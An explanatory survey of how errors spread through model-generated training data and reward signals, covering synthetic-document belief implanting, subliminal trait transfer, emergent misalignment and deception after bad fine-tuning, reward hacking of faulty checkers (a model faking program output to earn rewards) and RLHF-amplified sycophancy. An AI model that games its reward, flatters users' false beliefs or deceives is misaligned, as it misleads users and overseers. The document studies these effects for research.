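Choosing the right teacher also takes some verified labels. Li and Cai construct two situations that have the same two teachers, students and unlabeled data but different correct answers, and a different teacher deserves more weight in each. Unlabeled data can't distinguish them, however much is available. Comparing the teachers shows only how their errors differ, not what error they share. Choosing well takes a modest number of verified labels, though, because that number grows at most with the number of teachers, not with the number of features the student uses.

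### Teachers that make the same mistakes as the student

Before training starts, a developer can measure how similar a teacher's mistakes are to the student's. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure for multiple-choice questions that corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

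Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly and their errors are independent. They would both be right on 49% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on another 3%, so they would agree on 52% by chance. Two different wrong answers don't count as agreement. If the models actually agree on 76%, their similarity is (76 − 52)/(100 − 52), or 0.5.

Goel and colleagues paired four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and trained each pair on 15 of the text tasks, using the confidence loss. Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their teachers, with a correlation of −0.85. Part of this reflects the difference in accuracy between teacher and student, and controlling for that difference weakened the correlation to −0.35, which was still statistically significant. They point out that this doesn't establish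 causation, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing how capable it is.

On average, the students scored 75.1% before training and 82.5% after. Their teachers scored 79.2%, and students trained on correct labels scored 86.3%. To find where the gains came from, Goel and colleagues sorted the test questions by whether the teacher and the model trained on correct labels got them right. Where only the teacher was wrong, the students were right 71.9% of the time, so they had rejected many of its errors. Where only the teacher was right, the students were right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues conclude that students also learn things from the teacher that they didn't already know. Some of the 42.2% could be luck, because Burns and colleagues had converted these tasks to questions with two possible answers.

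Similarity between models also affects how they grade answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' written answers were correct, without a reference solution. Every judge tended to score models higher when their mistakes were similar to its own. The correlation between similarity and score remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the graded model's accuracy. A judge that shares a misconception with the model it grades is unlikely to mark the resulting answer wrong.

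Teachers that make different mistakes may be getting harder to find. Among 130 models on a public leaderboard, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when each was compared only with models from other developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. If the trend has continued in newer models, a student will gain less from a capable teacher's labels, and a second capable model will catch fewer of the first one's mistakes. A student that shares a starting point with its teacher can also pick up traits from it that are not visible in the training data.

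## What a model inherits from a single generator model

When a generator model writes whole documents or replies, the student model learns from the generator's facts, phrasing and choice of examples as well as its labels.

A single generator model produces every document from the same parameters, so its errors tend to recur across documents. If it has learned the wrong opening date for a bridge, generating more documents adds almost no evidence about the correct date.

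Sampling narrows the output further. Developers often use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 90%. Suppose a generator gives four one-word answers probabilities of 60%, 32%, 5% and 3%. Top-p sampling at 90% keeps the first two and raises their probabilities to 65% and 35%. The other two never appear, however many documents the generator writes.

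Prompts have a similar effect. A developer who wants 10,000 recipes will probably send the same few requests with small changes, so the generator starts each recipe from nearly the same text. People who write recipes have different kitchens and habits, and they write for different readers.

### How alike the outputs are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 replies to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of 25 language models. They compared replies by cosine similarity between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. One model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, while replies to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Replies from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models once wrote the same motto word for word.

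These scores overstate how similar the replies are, because two replies to the same request share a topic even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that between 20% and 32% of such pairs that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared topic doesn't explain all of the similarity.

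Schaeffer and colleagues also found repetition with a method that doesn't use embeddings. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had a language model label what each reply compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 replies. Time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics, so the most common answer was probably less dominant on most of the others.

Neither study measured how much people repeat each other. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared people with models on creative tasks and found that different models' replies resembled each other much more than different people's did.

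A developer might hope to avoid this repetition by using several generators. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, suggest that this would vary the style of the text more than its content. They compared 18 models on 25 measures, using this score for each measure:

similarity between models = (random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within a model)

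The random distance is measured between replies drawn at random across prompts and models. A score of 1 means that two models' replies differ no more than two replies from the same model, and 0 means that they differ as much as random pairs. For embeddings, the random, between-model and same-model distances were 0.895, 0.176 and 0.101, which gives a score of 0.91. For the way replies begin, they were 0.357, 0.324 and 0.068, which gives 0.11. The models therefore gave broadly similar content but opened their replies in very different ways.

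Between 2024 and 2026, models in five families became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures where their self-similarity changed significantly. The differences between models grew on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. A student trained on a single recent generator's output may therefore learn a narrower and more distinctive style than one trained on an older generator's output.

### The same wrong answers

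Models' replies can be similar because they are all correct, so to measure shared mistakes, Kim and colleagues took multiple-choice questions that two models both answered wrongly and counted how often the models chose the same wrong option.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

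Kim and colleagues found that every pair of HuggingFace models they tested agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Sharing a developer raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models agreed more, even after the researchers controlled for such shared features. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a different measure. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

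Some of these shared errors may come from misleading questions or wrong answer keys rather than from the models. The pattern still limits how much a second generator can contribute, because it is more likely than chance to make the same mistakes as the first, though it will often phrase them differently.

### Verbal habits

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one habit through several generations of the company's models. After GPT-5.1 launched in late 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The models used the creatures in metaphors on many subjects.

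The goblins came from a training reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so Nerdy replies averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other replies. When OpenAI compared training outputs with and without the creatures, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to those with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets checked.

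As training went on, mentions of goblins also became more common in replies without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion as in replies with it. OpenAI describes a loop in which developers use replies that mention goblins to train the next model, which then produces the word more readily. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality.

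As with the generator that always named carrots, no single reply looked wrong, and the problem was how often the habit appeared. OpenAI did not run an experiment to separate the effect of the reward from that of the reused replies, so the account is better evidence of where the habit came from than of how much each contributed.

### False facts in consistent documents

A generator can also repeat a false claim on request. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this to plant false facts in language models and measured how firmly they took hold. For each fact, they described a world in which it was true, such as one where bakers bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. A generator then wrote about 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and continued training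 Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on the mixture.

They planted 24 facts, one at a time, and tested each in several ways.

- **Indirect use.** They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, without mentioning the false temperature.
- **Pressure.** They told the model that its recent training had contained something false and asked it to reason from first principles. In another test, a second model argued against the claim over four turns.
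- **Internal representation.** They trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity, then applied them to the planted facts.

Plausible false facts passed most of these tests. Models used them in unrelated tasks and defended them in the debates. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, did not reliably weaken them in a second model. In the strictest version of the classifier test, run on a smaller Llama model, the classifier could not distinguish the most plausible false facts from real knowledge.

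False facts that contradict basic science were more fragile. A model trained on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems but recognized it as false when asked to find the error in a passage. So a model's existing knowledge limits what it can learn from a generator, as the weak-to-strong experiments also suggest. The probability the model assigned to a false answer before this training predicted much of the variation in how well the fact was instilled.

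When Slocum and colleagues varied the training documents, the false fact usually began to be learned at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Making the documents consistent with each other and more direct about the claim strengthened the effect a great deal, while making them more realistic helped much less. Replacing the experts and institutions they named with famous ones, invented ones or none at all made no difference. In the earlier experiments, a model gave more weight to sources with a good record, but here every source agreed, so none could have a better record than the others.

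In a further test, they kept the total at 40,000 documents but changed how many different prompts had produced them. The narrowest corpus consisted of paraphrases of the description itself. Direct questions drew the false answer about equally often with the narrowest and most varied corpora, but the varied corpus had much more influence on indirect tasks, such as the budget estimate. Its documents repeated the same error in different wording and settings, so the variety helped the error spread instead of diluting it.

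The synthetic documents also contained more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the researchers suspect that some of their classifiers used this to spot planted facts.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

The examples so far contain patterns that a careful reader could find by counting. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student model can also pick up a trait from data that never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in four steps in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

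1. They instructed a teacher model to love cats, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They deleted every reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, which left 10,000 examples.
3. They fine-tuned a student on these examples without the instruction about cats.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal and counted how often the reply contained "cat".

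The student sometimes named the teacher's animal much more often than before. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often also move towards related traits, and that the effects become more specific as training continues.

Cloud and colleagues saw the effect when teacher and student started from the same model, but not when they started from different ones. This suggests how numbers can carry a trait. The instruction about cats slightly changes which digits the teacher is likely to produce. A student with the same starting parameters can best match that change by making a similar internal change, which also affects what it says about animals. Another model would fit the same digits in some other way. Each example's gradient is tiny, but thousands of them push the student's parameters in the same direction. Nief and colleagues cite a study by Schrodi and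 colleagues in which the effect disappeared when training skipped the few positions where teacher and student would have produced different digits.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The capacity of this addition is called its rank. In the test of a preference for wolves, the untrained student mentioned a wolf in 8.9% of replies. The table shows the results when training included the student's default instructions, which identify it as Qwen.

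| Rank of the addition | Wolf, same instructions in the test | Wolf, no instructions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

Training all the parameters instead of a small addition eliminated the trait. Removing one line of instructions nearly eliminated it, as did setting the addition's rank too low or too high. The best rank differed between animals, a preference for dolphins never transferred, and a Llama model showed no effect. Nief and colleagues conclude that this channel is unreliable, but they tested only open models. They could not examine the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues had found the effect most reliably, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

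### Wrong advice that changes other behaviour

In other experiments, the training data is visibly wrong, but the damage appears on unrelated tasks. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. The most relevant experiments here mix wrong examples with right ones in different proportions.

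Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 requests in each of several fields, with a correct and a wrong reply to each. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on different mixtures of correct and wrong replies, each totaling 6,000 examples, and asked them 44 questions designed to bring out malicious or illegal suggestions. Ouyang, T and Jin (*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, 2025) ran a similar test with 10% to 90% of the examples correct. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) measured dishonesty in two smaller models trained on an ordinary dataset with wrong examples mixed in.

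| Source | Model and data | Effect | Share of wrong data at which it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, health advice | Malicious answers | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, code | Malicious answers | 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-4o, health, finance and law | Lower moral alignment | Above 75% |
| *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Clear deception | About 30% |
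| *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Clear deception | 2% |

The thresholds range from 2% to more than 75%, and the two studies of GPT-4o have conflicting results on health advice even though both used 6,000 examples. The choice of grader and the exact wording of the wrong answers probably matter a lot. Ouyang and colleagues are also inconsistent about small shares of wrong data. They report dramatic harm to performance at 10% to 25% in their abstract but call the effect insignificant in their results section. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) supports the low end, with substantial dishonesty after 1% to 5% of misaligned samples.

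In the classifier experiments, a wrong label usually had to outnumber the right one before the classifier predicted it instead. Several of these thresholds are far lower, and Wang and colleagues offer an explanation based on what the model learned before fine-tuning. They found an internal feature that is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o malicious, and reducing it made the damaged models behave better. On their account, a model can easily fit many different pieces of bad advice by acting more like such a character, but it then also picks up the character's other behaviour. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was wrong, well below the share at which the test questions revealed any change.

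The pieces of bad advice differ, so by content alone they look like the scattered errors of Case A, but the same kind of speaker would give all of them. The wrong answers in these mixtures were all of one kind and came from one model that was instructed to write them, so we can't tell from them whether the same share of honest mistakes by many people would have had a similar effect.

### Errors over several generations

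If a student's output becomes training data for the next student, errors can accumulate. Researchers call the loss of variety or quality that can follow "model collapse." Random errors, like the twelve wrong answers in Case A's documents, behave differently in this process from shared errors, like the one wrong answer in Case B's.

Suppose each model fits its corpus exactly and then generates the next corpus at a temperature of 0.5. The table shows the share of documents with the right answer. In the last two columns, half of every new corpus is fresh human text with the original mix of answers.

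| Corpus | Case A, model text only | Case B, model text only | Case A, half human | Case B, half human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human text | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| First after a model | 84% | 31% | 62% | 35% |
| Second | 99.7% | 16% | 68% | 32% |
| Third | Nearly 100% | 4% | 69% | 29% |
| In the long run | 100% | 0% | 69% | 25% |

With only model text, scattered errors vanish and the shared error reaches 100%. Fresh human text holds the shared error below 100% but also keeps reintroducing scattered errors. Human text stabilizes the mix but doesn't guarantee the right answer, and in Case B the corpus still ends up worse than the human text alone.

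If each model samples at a temperature of 1 instead, the expected share stays at 40%, and the actual share changes only through sampling noise. With 1,000 documents, it typically shifts by about 1.5 percentage points per generation in a random direction, and by about 5 points over ten generations. A generator that always shifted the share by 1.5 points in the same direction would move it by 15 points over the same period. Writing a million documents per generation would reduce the random drift to almost nothing but would not reduce the consistent shift.

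Sampling noise can permanently remove rare answers. If one document in 1,000 holds a minority opinion, a model that fits the corpus exactly and writes 1,000 new documents will omit that opinion 37% of the time. When that happens, the next model has no example of it to learn from, and only outside text can bring it back.

The calculation assumes that a model has learned only from its corpus, but real student models have learned from other text and may resist a false answer, as Llama did with the law of gravity. Developers also notice problems. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, dropped the reward and filtered out training examples that contained the creatures, although GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then.

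### Generated data that does little harm or helps

The Case A columns show how generated text can be better than the human text its generator was trained on, much as the chess networks outplayed the people whose games they learned from. Using a single generator also does not cause problems by itself. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on its own correct replies, the resulting models showed no emergent misalignment.

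Filtering can improve generated data further, but a filter misses the errors it shares with the generator. Suppose a generator answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A second model then answers them, and the developer keeps only the answers on which the two agree. The second model is right on 56 of the 70 and on 15 of the other 30, so it is about as accurate as the first. If the two agree on wrong answers as often as the models on Helm did, they choose the same wrong answer on 9 of the 15 questions that both get wrong. The developer keeps 56 right answers and 9 wrong ones, and the error rate falls from 30% to 14%. If the two had agreed on wrong answers only by chance, it would have fallen to about 8%. The two models share all the remaining errors, so running the same check again would remove none of them. Kim and colleagues found this flaw in models acting as judges, which overestimated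 the accuracy of weaker models by accepting wrong answers that the judges would have given themselves.

A small amount of later training can also outweigh a much larger amount of bad data. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and retrained it on fewer than 150 examples of secure code. Nearly all its malicious answers disappeared. Retraining on the same number of examples of good health advice also suppressed this general change in behaviour, reducing malicious answers to 0.5%, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

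Another option is to generate more varied text. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the variety of models' replies. The replies already included less common metaphors for time, so some of the variety was available without retraining. Such prompts would help most with errors of proportion, such as comparing time to a river too often. A generator that has the wrong date for a bridge will probably repeat it in any style.

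### One source compared with many

None of these experiments compares one generator with many authors at the same error rate. That comparison would need two corpora that cover the same questions and have equal shares of false documents. A single generator would make all the mistakes in one corpus, while many people or unrelated models would make them independently in the other.

Several studies cover part of this comparison. Krestnikov, and Burns and colleagues, held the error rate fixed and varied the kind of error, but not the number of sources. Geva and colleagues trained models on questions from different groups of human writers, but those questions were largely correct. Kim and colleagues measured how much models' errors overlap but did not train a student on them. Slocum and colleagues came closest to varying the number of sources, by using more or fewer prompts for the same 40,000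 documents, but every prompt went to a generator instructed to support one false claim.

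## Random and systematic errors in training by reward

In nearly all the experiments so far, the training examples existed before training began. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own examples. It samples several answers to a question, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A scoring error can therefore change the later training data. If the scorer rewards a certain kind of wrong answer, the model writes more answers of that kind and is rewarded for them more often.

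### How a checker's rewards change a model

When a program can check the answers, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The checker might compare a final number with an answer key or run the model's code against a set of tests. It gives 1 to an answer it accepts and 0 to an answer it rejects. A widely used algorithm, GRPO, then compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question:

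advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Suppose the model writes eight answers and the checker accepts two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of 1.7 and each rejected one −0.6. If the checker accepts all eight answers, or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

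A checker can make a mistake by rewarding a wrong answer (a false positive) or by withholding a reward from a right one (a false negative).

### Random errors and the factor J

Suppose the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability *a* and rejects a right one with probability *b*, whatever the answer looks like. A right answer then earns an average reward of 1 − *b*, and a wrong one earns *a*. The group mean takes the same amount off both, so the difference between them determines which answers gain:

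*J* = (1 − *b*) − *a* = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

*J* is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. If both error rates are η, *J* is 1 − 2η, which is also the factor by which random flips shrank the customs official's gap.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use *J* to predict how accuracy changes under GRPO. In their simplest case, a model gives either a right or a wrong answer to a question, and *p* is the probability of a wrong one. On average, *p* changes at the rate

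−λ · (*J*/σ) · *p*²(1−*p*)²

where λ is the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the direction. When *J* is above zero, wrong answers die out. When it is below zero they take over, and at exactly zero nothing pushes the model either way. Random errors with a positive *J* only slow learning down. For example, if both error rates are 25%, a model that is right half the time improves half as fast as it would with a perfect checker. The formula also shows that a model that never gives a right answer (*p* = 1) cannot improve, because the checker has nothing correct to reward.

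They tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping the test verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of new problems on its first attempt.

| *J* | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
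| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The threshold matches the formula, but accuracy fell further at −0.1 than such a small negative value would suggest. Rad and colleagues say this may be because failing models write longer answers, and the researchers' software gives zero to any answer over the length limit, which adds false negatives.

In the two rows with *J* = 0.3, false positives harm training more than false negatives. The formula offers one explanation. At the start, when 87% of answers are wrong, a checker that makes only false negatives gives few rewards, so σ is small and the model should improve about 2.3 times as fast as with a checker that makes only false positives. The advantage should reverse late in training, but these runs stopped long before that, and too early to show whether models with noisy rewards eventually catch up.

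### Limits on this tolerance

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checker errors, several of which support the theory. In a study by Lv and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on 500 competition mathematics problems even though the researchers had flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions. The model reached 75.9% with correct rewards. It learned nothing when they flipped the rewards on 50% of the questions, which makes *J* zero.

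Other models were less tolerant. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although a *J* of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. In work by Plesner and colleagues, flipping every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, but flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One possible reason is that when every answer in a group is wrong, flipping all the rewards still teaches the model nothing, whereas flipping one rewards a single wrong answer over the others.

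Many developers also add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Training then settles where the rewards and the penalty balance, and a smaller *J* puts that point closer to the original model. With this penalty, random errors lower the final accuracy however long training lasts. In a study that combined such a penalty with a fixed amount of training, random flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of that loss may have come from the study's unusual settings.

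### Errors that a model can seek out or avoid

Real checkers often make systematic errors. A checker may reject "1/2" because the answer key has 0.5, or accept any program that passes its three tests, even an incorrect one. A model can learn to avoid these false negatives or trigger these false positives, so the error rates change during training.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues built checkers with known patterns of error and used them to train two models, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters and OLMo3 with 7 billion. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They chose the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a perfect checker. Each of the 500 training steps used 64 new problems, with four answers to each. The table gives accuracy after training, measured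 on the first attempt at 500 other problems.

| Checker's errors | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 94% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82% | 87% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84% | 80% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula format | 85% | 93% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69% | 54% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64% | 54% |
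| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 1% | 2% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes into delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors mostly delayed learning, but OLMo still fell well short when half of its right answers went unrewarded. Systematic false negatives also delayed learning, because the models first stopped giving the kinds of answers the checker rejected and then learned the sums. This happened even when the checker rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly every right answer. Qwen learned to reply in Chinese and then improved.

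When the checker accepted near misses, training plateaued. By about step 50, it was accepting almost every wrong answer. Every answer in a group then earned the same reward, so the advantages were zero and learning stopped.

The word "python" cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6% for Qwen. The model began to write Python-like code and then made up the program's output instead of working out the sum. *J* alone can't predict this drop. A checker that makes only false positives has a *J* of at least 0, so under the formula accuracy never falls. But the formula assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to earn a reward, and here the checker rewarded every wrong answer containing "python" and no other wrong answers.

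The initial error rate did not predict the outcome either. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, keeping only those on one side of the correct answer. The checker gave fewer false positives at first, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided reward pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

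### Which rewarded habits do harm

Egashira and colleagues define conditional advantage to explain why "Certainly" stopped progress while "python" reversed it. They score every answer with a perfect checker, compute the advantages, and average them over the answers that contain the rewarded pattern. Suppose one of four answers is right, so it has an advantage of 1.7 and the wrong ones have −0.6. A phrase that appears in the right answer and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of about 0.6, while a phrase that appears only in wrong answers has −0.6.

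They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a checker that accepted any answer containing one particular three-word phrase. These four runs illustrate the pattern.

| Rewarded phrase | Answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
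| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

A common phrase associated with wrong answers caused a collapse. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions over and over. An equally unhelpful but rarer phrase faded before the model could exploit it. Phrases associated with right answers led to a plateau, whether common or rare, because the model could write the phrase and still do much of the arithmetic.

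The consistency of the error also mattered. When the checker rewarded "python" in only 80% of cases, the models learned very slowly, but their accuracy did not collapse completely. At 50%, they did not exploit the error at all and learned almost normally. A likely reason is that an answer relying on the word earned a reward only half the time, while a right answer always earned one.

The starting model matters too. The same faulty checker did no harm to a Qwen model already trained to follow instructions, because that model never wrote "python" in this task. With a perfect checker on one step in ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing the collapse took a perfect checker on every second step.

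The pattern held in three repeated runs and in a model with 32 billion parameters. However, these experiments used one arithmetic task and errors that the researchers designed, and real checkers can have several faults at once.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

A model can learn little from an error in its reward even when the error is perfectly consistent. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied existing faults in a public set of short Python exercises. Each exercise has about three tests, so some wrong programs pass, and the same wrong program passes every time. Zhang preregistered the main analyses, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 exercises. Five runs used the original tests as the reward, and five used a stricter set with about 105 tests per exercise.

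The leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points. Zhang scored the models on new exercises with the stricter kind of test. Models trained on the leaky tests did only 0.20 points worse there, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse. The registered threshold for meaningful harm was 1.5 points.

Wrong programs were not rewarded more often as training went on, either over 400 steps or in an 800-step follow-up with two other models. On most of the exercises where the faults were concentrated, passing programs from untrained models already gave the same wrong outputs at least as often. Zhang concludes that the leaky tests failed to correct existing mistakes but did not teach new ones. On the exercise with the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. No single habit earned rewards across exercises the way "python" did across sums, so the model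 had no general rule to learn. Krestnikov's fixed but unpredictable wrong answers had a similarly weak effect.

There was also less real error than there seemed to be. When Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones, only 48% were wrong. Many of the others had failed because the stricter tests were faulty. The models were small and the training short, so larger models might find patterns that these missed.

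### Answer keys with no right answers

Random errors can do more damage than systematic ones if no correct answers remain. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined earlier reports that a model could learn mathematics from an entirely wrong answer key. The key contained supposedly wrong answers from an untrained Qwen model, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of them were correct, for example because a problem had several valid answers. They removed these, leaving 12,769 problems, and trained the same Qwen model on different versions of the key.

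Rewarding the model for matching its own wrong answers left it 8.5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than rewarding it for matching correct ones. Rewarding it for matching a random whole number on each problem left it 6.7 to 27.8 points less accurate than the untrained model, even though Zhu and Kang stopped that run early because trial runs had collapsed.

A right answer never matches a wrong key, so the false-negative rate is 100% whether the key is a random number or the model's own wrong answer, and *J* is negative whenever a wrong answer happens to match. The formula therefore predicts that training will make the model worse. Training on random numbers did, but training on its own wrong answers left the model slightly better at solving problems on the first attempt. This small gain probably came from learning the required answer format, since a model rewarded only for using that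 format did at least as well. A random number rewards lucky guesses because it has no connection to the problem, whereas the model's own wrong answer at least comes from an attempt to solve it.

Both keys are consistent with the arithmetic of Case A, where 400 correct documents put the right answer ahead. Averaging can't recover the right answers from a key that contains none. The loss from the model's own mistakes grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

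Zhu and Kang found similar losses with errors made by people. In a sample of 600 questions that ask a model to write a database query, 62% of the reference queries were wrong. Models trained on the original sample were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on a corrected version. Methods that adjust for known error rates did not help much with wrong mathematical answers, because those errors depend on the question.

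### The wider evidence

Across their 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that how often a checker errs matters less than whether the model can find and reproduce the errors. False positives that the model can trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. Random errors mostly slow learning, and systematic errors that the model can't trigger lower accuracy gradually or do limited harm. Programs that match answers to a key mostly err by rejecting right answers, while language models used as judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. Replacing an answer key with a judge can therefore replace fairly harmless errors with dangerous ones.

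The survey also covers methods that treat the model's most common answer as the correct one. In one study, only 37% of these answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Wrong answers were scattered and rarely matched an incorrect most common answer, so the checker correctly rejected most of them. This protection can disappear once a model settles on one answer. In another study, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the training reward kept rising.

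The evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### Shared leanings in human preferences

No program can check whether a reply is tactful or well organized, so developers ask people to choose the better of two replies. They train a reward model to give each reply a score, and then train the language model to write replies with high scores. A common formula for the reward model, the Bradley–Terry model, sets

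*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose people choose the better of two replies 80% of the time. The gap between the replies' scores is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If a quarter of the choices flip at random, the better reply wins 65% of the time and the gap shrinks to 0.62, but the better reply still has the higher score. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% random labels scored 80% on a standard benchmark, and one trained only on random labels scored 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

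A leaning that many raters share moves the scores in one direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions can lean the same way on certain kinds of request, and that a reward model will probably learn the shift. In its example, a leaning moves a 50–50 choice to 53–47, which adds 0.12 to the gap between the scores. Adding more raters with the same leaning would not remove the shift.

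A small shift can grow when the language model trains on the scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. In an idealized version of the training, each reply's new probability is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × score)

where β measures how strongly training pursues the reward. Suppose the model originally agrees with a false claim half the time, and agreeing replies score 0.12 higher than corrections. With β = 1, it agrees 53% of the time, the same as the raters. With β = 10, it agrees 77% of the time. If it had originally agreed only 1% of the time, the figure would rise only to about 3%, so a model that is confident of the facts has some protection. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues report that such gaps in scores were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they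 tried.

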